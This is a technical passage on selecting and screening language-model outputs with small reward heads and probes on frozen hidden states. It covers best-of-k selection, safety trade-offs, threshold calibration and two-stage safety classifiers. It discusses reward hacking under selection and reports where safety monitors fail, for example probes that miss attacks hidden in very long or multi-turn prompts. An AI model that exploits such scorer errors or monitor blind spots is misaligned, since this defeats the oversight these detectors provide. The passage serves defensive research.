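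The proof uses the law of large numbers. For a given set of $k$ samples, the probability of returning $y$ is the fraction of samples equal to $y$, times $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, divided by the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the samples. As $k$ grows, the fraction approaches $p_0(y)$ and the average approaches $Z$.

This limit is the best possible answer to a particular trade-off. Among all distributions $q$ over responses, it maximises

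$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log \frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}$ over responses drawn from $q$. It is zero when $q$ matches the generator and grows as $q$ departs from it. To see why $\pi^*$ is optimal, solve its formula for the score, which gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{p_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$, and substitute this into the trade-off. The result is

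$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the second term depends on $q$, and it vanishes when $q = \pi^*$.

For example, suppose the generator writes response A 90% of the time and response B 10% of the time, and the head scores them 0 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, softmax selection returns B 17% of the time at $k = 2$, and this share approaches 45% as $k$ grows. Best-of-$k$ has no such ceiling and returns B more than 99% of the time at $k = 48$, which is a problem if the head has overrated B.

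The theorem may have little bearing on feasible values of $k$. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that drawing from $\pi^*$ by rejection sampling, which accepts or discards responses one at a time, can take about $e^{R/\beta}$ draws, where $R$ is the range of the scores. For a range of 2, that is about 7 draws at $\beta = 1$ and almost 500 million at $\beta = 0.1$.

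### Q-Probe's results

Li and colleagues tested Q-Probe on human preferences with a LLaMA-7B model that had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained the head on 40,067 preference pairs, a fifth of the pairs in three public datasets combined. For each test prompt, they sampled 48 responses and returned the one with the highest score. GPT-4 then compared that response with the one people had preferred in the dataset. In the table, PPO, DPO and KTO are methods that fine-tune the generator.

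| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Generator alone | 37.9% |
| PPO | 44.1% |
| DPO | 45.0% |
| Q-Probe | 50.1% |
| KTO | 51.5% |
| Q-Probe on the generator tuned with KTO | 55.0% |
| Perfect choice among the 48 responses | 91.6% |

This is an early result on a weak model, and the comparison is uneven. Q-Probe had a fifth as much training data as the fine-tuned models, but 48 attempts at each prompt instead of one. The run also used $\beta = 0$, which removed the theorem's penalty for departing from the generator.

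The head gained about 12 of the 54 points available from a perfect choice. Some of the remaining gap isn't real, because GPT-4 judged 48 attempts and could have overrated any of them. Even so, much of the room for improvement is probably in the scoring. Larger heads with two or three layers didn't help because they overfitted, and the linear head's win rate levelled off at about 40,000 training pairs. The smallest training set in this comparison had about 10,000 pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how Q-Probe would do with 1,000.

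In a second experiment, the head chose among programs that Code-LLaMA-7B had written. The training set had only 464 programming problems, but each came with many sampled programs, which were labeled by automatic tests. The head had not trained on any of the problems in HumanEval. All scorers in the table chose among 48 programs.

| Method | Test problems solved | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 29% | 24% |
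| Always taking the likeliest next token | 38% | 30% |
| Generator fine-tuned on correct programs with LoRA | 42% | 32% |
| Scorer fine-tuned with LoRA | 34% | 26% |
| Q-Probe trained to predict correctness (squared error) | 38% | 29% |
| Q-Probe trained for selection | 46% | 34% |
| The same, with five solved examples in the prompt | 52% | 39% |
| Perfect choice | 76% | 77% |

Using the squared-error head to choose among 48 programs easily beat picking one at random, but it only matched taking the most likely token at each step, which requires generating just one program. Developers should therefore compare selection with the generator's best setting without selection.

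The better head differs only in its loss. Li and colleagues used softmax to compute each program's probability of being chosen from a group of samples for the same problem. They multiplied this probability by the difference between the program's reward (1 if it passed the tests, 0 if not) and the average reward, then trained the head to maximize the sum. The other head scored each program separately and partly learned which problems were hard, which doesn't help it choose among answers to one problem. The Bradley-Terry loss also avoids this because it always compares responses to the same prompt.

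Q-Probe also raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 25% for a random sample to 45%. When GPT-3.5 was the generator, Li and colleagues could not access its hidden states, so they used CodeLlama-70B's instead, and the share of test problems solved rose from 65% to 69%. A linear head on embeddings from OpenAI's text-search model gave almost no gain. A separate model can therefore supply the head's inputs, but the gain depends on that model's quality.

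### A linear head that reads every token

SWIFT, the scorer by Guo and colleagues, is still linear but reads the hidden states of all layers at every token. For token $t$, it computes a reward $r_t$ and a weight $g_t$ between 0 and 1, each from its own weighted sum, and the response's score is

$$R = \frac{\sum_t g_t\, r_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

SWIFT was trained on eight solutions to each of 6,000 questions, with each solution labelled right or wrong. Llama-3.1-8B solves 47.2% of the competition mathematics problems with one sample. Choosing among 64 solutions with SWIFT raised this to 62.6%, while the best of six ordinary reward models reached 53.4%. On questions about what a piece of code does, SWIFT raised accuracy from 47.6% to 85.0%.

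SWIFT averaged 74.5% over three mathematics datasets using only layers 16, 24, 28 and 32, compared with 74.6% using all layers, so reading every layer seems unnecessary here. The results are impressive for such a small scorer, but the tasks have answers a program can check. SWIFT used 48,000 labelled solutions per dataset, which would be expensive if a physician or a security expert had to label each one. Guo and colleagues did not test SWIFT on safety or on preferences between acceptable answers.

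### Balancing helpfulness against safety

A developer who trains separate heads for helpfulness and harm needs a way to combine their scores. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, propose a method called LARA, which ranks responses by

$$r(x, y) - \lambda\, c(x, y)$$

where $r$ is the helpfulness score, $c$ is the harm score (the "cost") and $\lambda$ is the price of a unit of harm. Suppose response A has a helpfulness of 3 and a cost of 2, and response B has a helpfulness of 2 and a cost of 0. A wins if $\lambda$ is below 0.5, and B wins if it is above.

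LARA replaces guesswork about $\lambda$ with a budget $\tau$ for the average cost. The developer samples responses to a set of calibration prompts and finds the $\lambda$ that minimises

$$g(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x \left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_0}\, e^{(r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y))/\beta}\right] + \lambda \tau$$

The slope of $g$ is $\tau$ minus the average cost under the softmax limit $\pi^*$ for the combined score. If that average exceeds $\tau$, the slope is negative and $\lambda$ has to rise. The average cost never increases as $\lambda$ rises, so a binary search finds the right $\lambda$. Chittepu and colleagues used 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. They repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of the prompts, which took two minutes, and chose a $\lambda$ near the top of the resulting range as a precaution.

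The table shows what happened when they used best-of-20 selection with Llama-3.2-3B under different budgets.

| Budget for the average cost | $\lambda$ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | |

The selected responses met every achievable budget, but the weight on safety, $\lambda$, rose steeply as the budget tightened. Going from −4.25 to −4.50 multiplied $\lambda$ by ten, which leaves helpfulness with very little influence on the choice. No weight was high enough to meet a budget of −5.00, because the generator didn't write responses that safe often enough.

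A budget in these units is also hard to set. Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model with the Bradley-Terry loss, which leaves the zero point of its scores undefined, and they ended up with a budget of −4 for Llama and 0.8 for a Qwen model. Neither figure measures how many responses are harmful. The average cost can also stay within budget while a few responses are very dangerous.

When two published scoring models judged responses to 1,024 prompts, LARA with best-of-20 had the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the methods that leave the generator frozen, though one fine-tuning method did better still. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, changing $\lambda$ made almost no difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini's tendency to rate helpful responses as safe (its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models). That may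 be right, but the same pattern would appear if selection had exploited quirks that the cost model shares with the scoring models. Human ratings of the selected responses would help settle this. LARA's $r$ and $c$ came from separately trained models, but the same arithmetic would work with two small heads on one frozen backbone.

### Preferences that no score can represent

A single score can also misrepresent preferences that aren't circular. Suppose 60% of experts prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 95% prefer B to C. Most experts prefer A to either alternative, but if each comparison is equally common, the Bradley-Terry model gives B the highest score because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

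Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, use pairwise preferences instead of scores. They sample $k$ responses and use a preference model to estimate, for every pair, the probability that people prefer one to the other. They then compute the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each pick a response. The equilibrium gives each response a probability of being returned, chosen so that no single response beats one drawn with these probabilities more than half the time. In the example above, the equilibrium always returns A. When three responses have circular preferences with equal margins, it returns each a third of the time.

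With 64 samples from an 8B Llama model, the method raised the win rate against reference answers from 62.9% to 73.5% on summaries, from 44.1% to 68.8% on general helpfulness and from 23.9% to 48.8% on following instructions. The baseline was a single unselected response, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from the equilibrium and how much from having 64 samples to choose from. Each win rate is based on only 100 prompts, but the gains on helpfulness and following instructions are far too large to be due to chance.

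Comparing every pair of 64 responses requires 2,016 comparisons, while a reward head computes only 64 scores. Pairwise comparison also needs a head that takes in the hidden states of both responses and can represent circular preferences. For a narrow domain with one agreed standard, the ordinary reward head seems better to start with.

### Steering the text token by token

Instead of waiting for complete responses, a system can use the scores during generation. At each step, token-level guidance changes the probability of the next token $y_t$ to

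$$P(y_t) \propto p_0(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})\; e^{\,w\, r(x,\, y_{1:t})}$$

where $y_{1:t}$ is the text so far including the candidate token and $w$ sets the strength of the guidance. If the generator gives two candidates probabilities of 70% and 30%, the head scores the resulting texts 0 and 1, and $w = 2$, the second candidate's probability rises to 76%.

Guiding generation is difficult because the head was trained on complete responses but has to score unfinished ones. A response that begins "Attackers usually guess passwords by" may turn into advice for defenders or instructions for a break-in. Chittepu and colleagues compared three ways to handle this. ARGS applies a scorer for complete responses to the unfinished text. PARGS trains on unfinished texts but gives each the label of the full response, even though a bad response can begin well. CD-Q trains its scorer to predict the reward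 that the finished response will get on average, which is the quantity needed for guidance.

The published scoring models rated responses from CD-Q, ARGS and PARGS as less helpful than the unguided generator's, though CD-Q did best of the three. Best-of-20 balanced helpfulness and safety better. GPT-4o-mini rated CD-Q more favourably but still rated ARGS and PARGS as unhelpful. All of these scorers were full language models, and a small head has less capacity, so choosing among complete responses is the safer default.

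Guidance doesn't necessarily take less compute than choosing among complete responses. The reward head needs a candidate token's hidden state, so the backbone must process each candidate before the head can score it. Scoring 50 candidates at each of 500 steps therefore means processing 25,000 tokens, about as many as generating 50 complete responses. CD-Q can avoid this by predicting the values of all possible next tokens at once, but that requires a much larger output layer than a head that produces a single score.

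### When none of the samples is acceptable

Selection can only return a response the generator has produced. If a fraction $q$ of its responses to a prompt are acceptable, the chance that $k$ samples include at least one is $1 - (1 - q)^k$. With $q = 1\%$, 16 samples contain an acceptable response only 15% of the time, and it takes about 300 samples to reach 95%.

A model's success rate on difficult prompts is often far below its average. In the Q-Probe experiment, Code-LLaMA-7B's average success rate was 29% per attempt, but all 48 attempts failed on 24% of the test problems. If every problem had a 29% chance of success per attempt, 48 attempts would almost never all fail. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is still necessary when the generator almost never writes a good response.

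Best-of-$k$ always returns a response, so when all the samples are dangerous, it returns the dangerous response with the highest score. A system for high-stakes use therefore also needs a cut-off. If the best response scores below it, the system sends a fixed refusal or passes the request to a person. The developer should calibrate this cut-off on responses selected by best-of-$k$, not on random ones. If 1% of unacceptable responses score above the cut-off, the best of 16 unacceptable responses will do so about 15% of the time.

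### When selection favours the head's mistakes

The same arithmetic makes large values of $k$ risky even when good responses are common. Suppose 20% of a generator's responses are good, 79% are poor, and 1% are seriously flawed. The head ranks the flawed responses first, then the good ones, then the poor ones. Best-of-$k$ returns a good response if the samples include at least one good response and no flawed ones, which has probability $0.99^k - 0.79^k$.

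| Samples ($k$) | 1 | 4 | 14 | 48 | 64 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns a good response | 20% | 57% | 83% | 62% | 53% | 5% |

This rise and fall is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking. Only about 2% of random pairs include a flawed response, so the head in this example orders about 98% of random pairs correctly. A head can therefore have high accuracy on preference pairs and still give terrible results at large $k$, because selection depends on the few responses with the highest scores.

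A standard formula measures how far best-of-$k$ moves away from the generator. Let $u$ be the percentile of a response's score among everything the generator might write, as a number from 0 to 1. All $k$ samples fall below $u$ with probability $u^k$, so the percentile of the best one has density $k u^{k-1}$. The density for a single random response is 1 everywhere, and the KL divergence between the two is

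$$\int_0^1 k u^{k-1} \log\left(k u^{k-1}\right) du = \log k - \frac{k-1}{k}$$

This is 0.64 for $k = 4$, 1.84 for 16 and 2.89 for 48. The formula is exact if the scores have a continuous distribution. A language model can write only a discrete set of responses, so in practice the formula gives an upper bound, even if every response has a different score. No response can become more than $k$ times as likely as before, which limits the risk from extremely rare failures. But the formula does not measure whether the shift improves the responses. In the table above, the bound rises by only 1.5 between 14 and 64 samples, while the share of good responses falls by 30 percentage points.

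Ministral-8B answers 56.6% of a set of algebra questions correctly with one sample. The next table shows its accuracy when different scorers, including the reward models that Guo and colleagues used for comparison, choose among several of its answers.

| Scorer | 4 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B, a general reward model | 48.4% | 34.6% | 27.2% |
| Eurus-7B, fine-tuned on the experiment's data | 71.2% | 71.8% | 71.0% |
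| SWIFT | 75.2% | 75.8% | 78.0% |

With the original Eurus-7B, selection was worse than picking at random, and more samples made it worse. On the same questions with answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the same scorer raised accuracy from 53.6% to 60.6% at 16 samples, but accuracy fell to 56.8% at 64. Whether a scorer works therefore depends on the generator as well as the subject, which is another reason to train the head on responses from the model it will be used with.

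Huang and colleagues derived a bound with the same shape. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the gap in true reward between best-of-$k$ and an ideal way of responding is at most

$$\frac{R\, C}{k} + \varepsilon \sqrt{k}$$

Here $R$ is the maximum reward, $C$ is larger when the generator rarely writes the ideal responses, and $\varepsilon$ is the typical error of the scores. As the number of samples $k$ grows, the first term shrinks because there are more good responses to choose from, and the second grows because there are more scoring errors that can affect the choice. The best $k$ is proportional to $(RC/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, so reducing the head's error to one-eighth makes the best $k$ four times as large.

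Their experiments used values of $k$ up to 8,192. On school mathematics problems with the small model Phi-3-Mini, selection with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while a 7-billion-parameter one raised it by 13.1%. They also tested a more cautious rule in which a response's weight, above a cut-off, rises in proportion to its score instead of exponentially. With the smaller reward model, this rule turned the loss into a gain of 0.9%. With the larger one, it gave a gain of 12.4%, slightly below the 13.1% achieved without it.

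Researchers disagree about whether such rules are worth having. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-$k$ can fall short of the best achievable average reward, even with the ideal $k$. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reply that this result depends on measuring success by average reward and scorer quality by squared error. Best-of-$k$ with a well-chosen $k$ is optimal when success is measured by win rate and scorer quality by the share of pairs the scorer orders wrongly. These measures suit a reward head better because preference pairs determine an order but not a meaningful numerical reward. Both groups find that best-of-$k$ can fail when $k$ is too large.

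### Choosing k and paying for the samples

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose tuning $k$ or $\beta$ against trusted scores, which could come from experts or a much larger model. The best $\beta$ for softmax selection is the value at which higher scores no longer go with higher quality among the responses the system would return. In a simulation where the scorer was wrong only about the top 5% of responses, softmax with a tuned $\beta$ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-$k$ once $k$ reached about 50. They also tried small scorers trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs. In some runs, the true reward rose and then fell. When a scorer conflicted with true quality from the start, the best choice was not to select at all.

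Their search relies on a theorem that the true reward has at most one peak or trough as $k$ grows. They state it for any true reward, but it also requires, roughly, that quality change direction at most once as the score rises. Suppose the responses in the bottom half of the scores are good, those from the 50th to the 90th percentile are bad, those from the 90th to the 99th are good and the top 1% are bad. The chance of returning a good response then falls from 59% at $k = 1$ to 37% at $k = 3$, climbs to 71% at $k = 25$ and falls again. It is safer to plot the whole curve, which a developer can do by taking 100 prompts, finding the response that the head scores highest among 1, 4, 16 and 64 samples for each, and having experts rate those 400 responses without knowing how many samples each was chosen from.

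The other reason to keep $k$ small is the computation needed to generate the responses. Forty-eight responses of 500 tokens each come to 24,000 generated tokens per prompt. The generator can write them in parallel, so users wait much less than 48 times as long, but every request still requires the full computation. The head takes very little computation to train, since Li and colleagues trained theirs in a few seconds, compared with several hours for LoRA.

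Each extra sample also adds less than the one before. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 5 is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 50 is 2.25 above it, so ten times the computation less than doubles the gain. In Q-Probe's preference experiment, most of the improvement came by about $k = 5$. A system can save more computation by generating one response first and sampling others only if its score is too low. If 90% of first responses pass and the rest lead to 15 more samples, the average is 2.5 responses per prompt. This requires a cut-off that corresponds to the same quality for every prompt, which preference pairs alone can't provide.

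## Setting a threshold and testing the head for high-stakes use

The threshold is the score below which a system blocks a response or sends it to a person. For high-stakes uses, developers have to measure how often the threshold lets a harmful response through and how often it stops a harmless one.

### Why accuracy on pairs is not enough

Accuracy on preference pairs measures only how well the head ranks responses to the same prompt, but a threshold applies the same cutoff to every prompt. Pairwise training doesn't determine the zero point or any shift shared by all of a prompt's scores, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends calibrating the scores separately before using them for safety decisions.

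Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (*Poolwise*, 2026) measured the problem on six published reward models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights. For each model, they found the threshold that kept the top 30% of responses in one half of HelpSteer, a public set of rated responses. For five of the six models, this threshold kept 26–35% of the other half but 46–60% of the responses in a newer set, HelpSteer2. Part of the increase may be legitimate, since the newer responses could be better, but the scores alone can't show how much.

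They also trained small reward models with two different losses. The first loss penalised only errors in the gaps between responses to the same prompt, and the second also penalised errors in each prompt's average score. At 1.7 billion weights, the model trained with the first loss ordered 76.1% of test pairs correctly, and the model trained with the second ordered 75.3% correctly. But when each model picked the best 30% of responses across all prompts, the first model's choices had a mean human rating 0.118 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 4.

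Subtracting each prompt's average score doesn't solve the problem. It lowered the mean rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six published models. Some prompts do get better responses than others, and the subtraction discards that information.

### Setting the threshold from single responses

To set a threshold, developers need a second dataset in which experts label single responses as acceptable or unacceptable. The prompts should come from real use, and the responses should come from the whole system, including any best-of-$k$ selection. The developers choose a false positive rate, which is the share of acceptable responses they are willing to flag, and set the threshold so that this share scores below it. With 1,000 acceptable responses and a false positive rate of 1%, ten should score below the threshold.

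The false positive rate in later use will differ somewhat, even if the traffic stays the same. If the scores are continuously distributed and the threshold equals the eleventh-lowest of 1,000, the true rate has a 95% chance of being between about 0.55% and 1.8%. With 100 acceptable responses and one below the threshold, the range is 0.2% to 5.4%.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a more general guarantee. If $m$ is the number of independent acceptable examples and $q$ is the budget, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

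$$\text{false positive rate} \le q + \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

For 1,000 examples, a budget of 1% and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 5.3%. The limit is this loose because the proof covers every possible threshold at once. Neither calculation limits the share of harmful responses that the head misses. Measuring that share requires labelled unacceptable responses.

With both kinds of example, developers can choose a threshold by weighing false alarms against missed cases. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted average of error rates for their probes, which detect cyberattack requests. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions. These weights reflect both how rare attacks are and how much each error matters, so a hospital would need different ones.

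Preference data can also supply a zero point if annotators are free to reject both responses. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, treat rejection as a third option with a score of zero. The chance that an annotator picks response 1 is then

$$P(\text{response 1}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{1 + e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

If the responses score 1 and −1, the annotator picks the first 67% of the time, the second 9%, and neither 24%. A positive score means people would usually prefer the response to nothing.

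In an experiment on the sentiment of film reviews, this approach accepted 70% fewer inadequate responses than ordinary best-of-$k$. The comparison favors this approach because ordinary best-of-$k$ always returns a response, and any sensible rule for declining to answer would avoid some bad ones. Still, the approach requires only one more option on the annotation form. Developers should keep the rejections in their natural proportion, since discarding half of them would raise every score by $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

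### Calibrating on the traffic the head will meet

A threshold set on curated prompts can fail on prompts from real users. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors of attempts to bypass safeguards on four chat models. They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. A linear probe on Llama-2 then flagged 19.8% of harmless prompts from real users. A more elaborate detector, which compares a prompt's hidden states with those of known harmless and malicious prompts, flagged 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the chat model.

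Resetting the thresholds on real prompts brought false positives closer to the budget. It also showed that the detectors missed most attacks of some kinds, in some cases despite a high AUROC. With the earlier thresholds, the detectors had caught more attacks partly because they flagged so many prompts of all kinds.

Thresholds also transfer poorly between subject areas. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), the best threshold for classifying malicious prompts varies from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on another. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) fitted one direction in a model's hidden states to examples of acceptable and unacceptable text from many sources. Its average AUROC was 0.73 on sources left out of the fitting, compared with 0.85 when it was fitted to the source being tested. The threshold transferred far worse, with the false positive rate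 at 95% detection rising to as much as 77–94% when they kept one threshold across fields. A developer who uses a head in a new field therefore needs new labelled responses from that field to set the threshold, even if the head still ranks responses fairly well.

### When harmful cases are rare

Suppose a system handles a million exchanges, of which 0.1% are harmful, and the head catches 95% of the harmful ones with a false positive rate of 1%.

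| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 8.7% of the 10,940 flags are correct. Reviewing them all would take one person about 365 hours at two minutes each. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095%. If 10% of the exchanges were harmful, 91% of the flags would be correct even at the original false positive rate, so the share of correct flags depends on how common harmful exchanges are as well as on the head.

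Probabilities need the same adjustment for how common harmful responses are. Many test sets are half harmful and half harmless. If a head that is well calibrated on such a set gives a response a 95% chance of being harmful, the odds are 19 to 1. In traffic where only one exchange in a thousand is harmful, the same score corresponds to odds of 19 to 999, or a 1.9% chance.

AUROC can hide a weakness at low false positive rates because it averages over all thresholds. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes on one layer of a frozen Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the roughly 8,000 training examples. They tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes, mental-health posts and conversations with software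 tools.

The best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.91, similar to that of medium-sized language models that McKenzie and colleagues prompted or fine-tuned for the task. It needed about a millionth of the computation. But at a false positive rate of 1%, it caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language model caught 55%. In the million exchanges above, the probe would correctly flag 430 and again falsely flag 9,990.

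Even these results may be optimistic. GPT-4o also labelled the test sets, and McKenzie and colleagues removed examples that it labelled ambiguous. The probe's probabilities were poorly calibrated on two of the datasets, and it tended to underestimate the stakes on most datasets. Some errors came from single words. For example, the probe classified a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not the same message without the word "emergency".

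This study, Kramár and colleagues' work on Gemini, and a later Anthropic study are the most useful evidence here about deploying small functions of hidden states. All three used probes trained on labels for single texts rather than on preference pairs, so they are indirect evidence for reward heads.

### How many test cases are enough

A test with no misses only puts an upper limit on the head's true miss rate. If that rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ independent harmful cases is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 1\%$ and $n = 300$, this is 4.9%. A perfect result on 300 cases therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 1%.

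If the head misses none of $n$ harmful cases, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about $3/n$, so bringing the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a miss. Three misses in 300 cases give an observed rate of 1% but an upper limit of about 2.6%. If the 300 cases cover 12 kinds of harm equally, each kind has only 25 cases, and even with no misses among them, the upper limit for that kind is about 11%. A developer who worries about a particular hazard needs a separate, larger test for it.

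The cases also have to be independent. A set of 300 rewordings of ten requests contains much less information than 300 different requests. Tehabsim and colleagues found this problem in a published test set whose prompts all shared one underlying request, so they built a version with 850 distinct requests. They recommend reporting the false positive rate on realistic traffic and the detection rate for each kind of attack at a stated threshold.

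Random sampling won't find enough harmful cases. At a base rate of 0.1%, an expert would have to label about 300,000 exchanges to find 300. Finding misses among the unflagged exchanges is harder still. In the table above, only about one in 20,000 of these is harmful, so labelling a thousand at random has a 5% chance of finding any. Developers can label more of the exchanges that score close to the threshold, but they will also need experts to write or collect harmful cases. The test cases must be different from those used to set the threshold, because a threshold chosen to catch all 300 cases will catch them again even if it misses new ones.

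A small test can also show whether the head's judgments depend on the rule it is supposed to apply. Sadhu and colleagues give the example of a rule that companies must delete personal data within 90 days, and a company that kept it for 400. A detector correctly flags this case, but still flags it when an unrelated rule replaces the original. None of the probes and fast detectors they tested depended properly on the rule. A hospital could run a similar check by pairing the same response with two policies, only one of which permits it.

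It also helps to compare the head with a classifier that only counts words. Sadhu and colleagues examined seven compliance benchmarks. On four of them, such a classifier did so well without seeing the rule that the benchmark could not show whether a detector understood the rule. On one of those four, the classifier's AUROC was 0.98, while their own probe's was 0.78. If a word-counting classifier does as well as the head, either the test is too easy or the head has learned little beyond word counts.

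### Testing on inputs unlike the training data

Kramár and colleagues studied this kind of distribution shift most directly. Their probes read the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts, including attacks under 10,000 tokens and harmless security questions that experts wrote to resemble attacks. The test sets also included prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, in which harmful requests appeared before, between or after large amounts of computer code.

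| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks over several turns missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaging all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Attention within short windows, keeping the highest | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Highest-scoring single tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% |
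| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

The linear probe failed because a request of a hundred tokens makes up only about 0.01% of the average over a 900,000-token prompt. Attention pooling doesn't help enough at such lengths. If one token's attention score is 8 higher than every other token's, its weight is about 3,000 ($e^8$) times theirs. That gives it 86% of the total weight in a 500-token prompt, but only 0.3% in a 900,000-token prompt.

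Training on long prompts fixed most of the problem but required 22 times the computing resources, because the hidden states no longer fitted in the processors' memory. The windowed probe, which keeps the highest attention-weighted average over any ten neighbouring tokens, did nearly as well when trained only on short prompts. Using the highest single-token scores missed even fewer attacks but flagged far more harmless prompts, because a longer text has more chances to contain one misleading token.

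No detector was best on every test. The windowed probe missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks as the prompted Gemini model, but wrongly flagged 6.7% of the short, harmless security questions, while Gemini flagged 14.1%. A developer should therefore list how real inputs will differ from the training data, such as in length, language or number of turns, and build a separate test for each difference.

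A few examples from the new setting can also help in training. In the high-stakes study, adding 32 labelled examples from the intended use noticeably improved the probes, and the original synthetic data remained useful even with 256 of these examples.

### Passing suspicious cases to a costlier model

A head that produces too many false alarms can still be useful if it is only used to select cases for closer review. In two-stage screening, the head scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second model that is more accurate but uses more compute. The second model makes the final decision.

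Suppose the developers lower the head's threshold so that it catches 98% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. From the million exchanges above, it passes 980 harmful and 49,950 harmless ones to the second model. If that model catches 97% of the harmful exchanges it sees and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the system produces about 951 correct flags and 500 false ones. About two thirds of the flags are now correct, up from 8.7%, and the second model, which costs more to run, has processed only about 5% of the traffic.

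The second model can't catch the 20 harmful exchanges that the head missed. Its false positive rate is also likely to be higher than in a test on random traffic, because the head sends it the harmless exchanges that look most harmful. Developers therefore have to test the two stages together.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) gives the most detailed account of such a system in service. The system screens Anthropic's Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe on the hidden states of all layers, which scores the response as Claude writes it. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, and an exchange labelled harmful may begin with harmless text. Training averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, and the loss gives most weight to the passages that score as most harmful, so that the probe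 isn't penalised for scoring a harmless opening as harmless.

When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The final score is a weighted average of the two, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for Haiku. Averaging helps because the probe and Haiku tend to make different mistakes.

In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic for a second check, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%. It used about 40 times less computation than a single fine-tuned model that examined every exchange. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the main model, Claude Opus 4.

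Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But in the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, their version of the previous generation refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the single fine-tuned model refused 0.038%. Adding the probe therefore mainly reduced computation rather than refusals. The 0.05% includes any correct refusals and doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

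The other two studies used different rules for choosing which cases to pass on. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds. Their system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one and sends the rest to Gemini. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars were wide.

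McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases with probe scores closest to the median to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model. Sending 40% of cases this way worked as well as sending all of them. But half of their test cases were high-stakes, so the median fell where the probe was least certain. In traffic with very few harmful exchanges, the median exchange is plainly harmless, and they advise against using this rule in a real system.

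A developer who already has a reward head could train a probe on the same hidden states, using the labelled responses collected for the threshold. The head would choose among responses, and the probe would flag those that need review, since its labels match that decision. People who deliberately look for errors in a head or probe can find them, so a high-stakes system needs other safeguards.

### Keeping the head up to date

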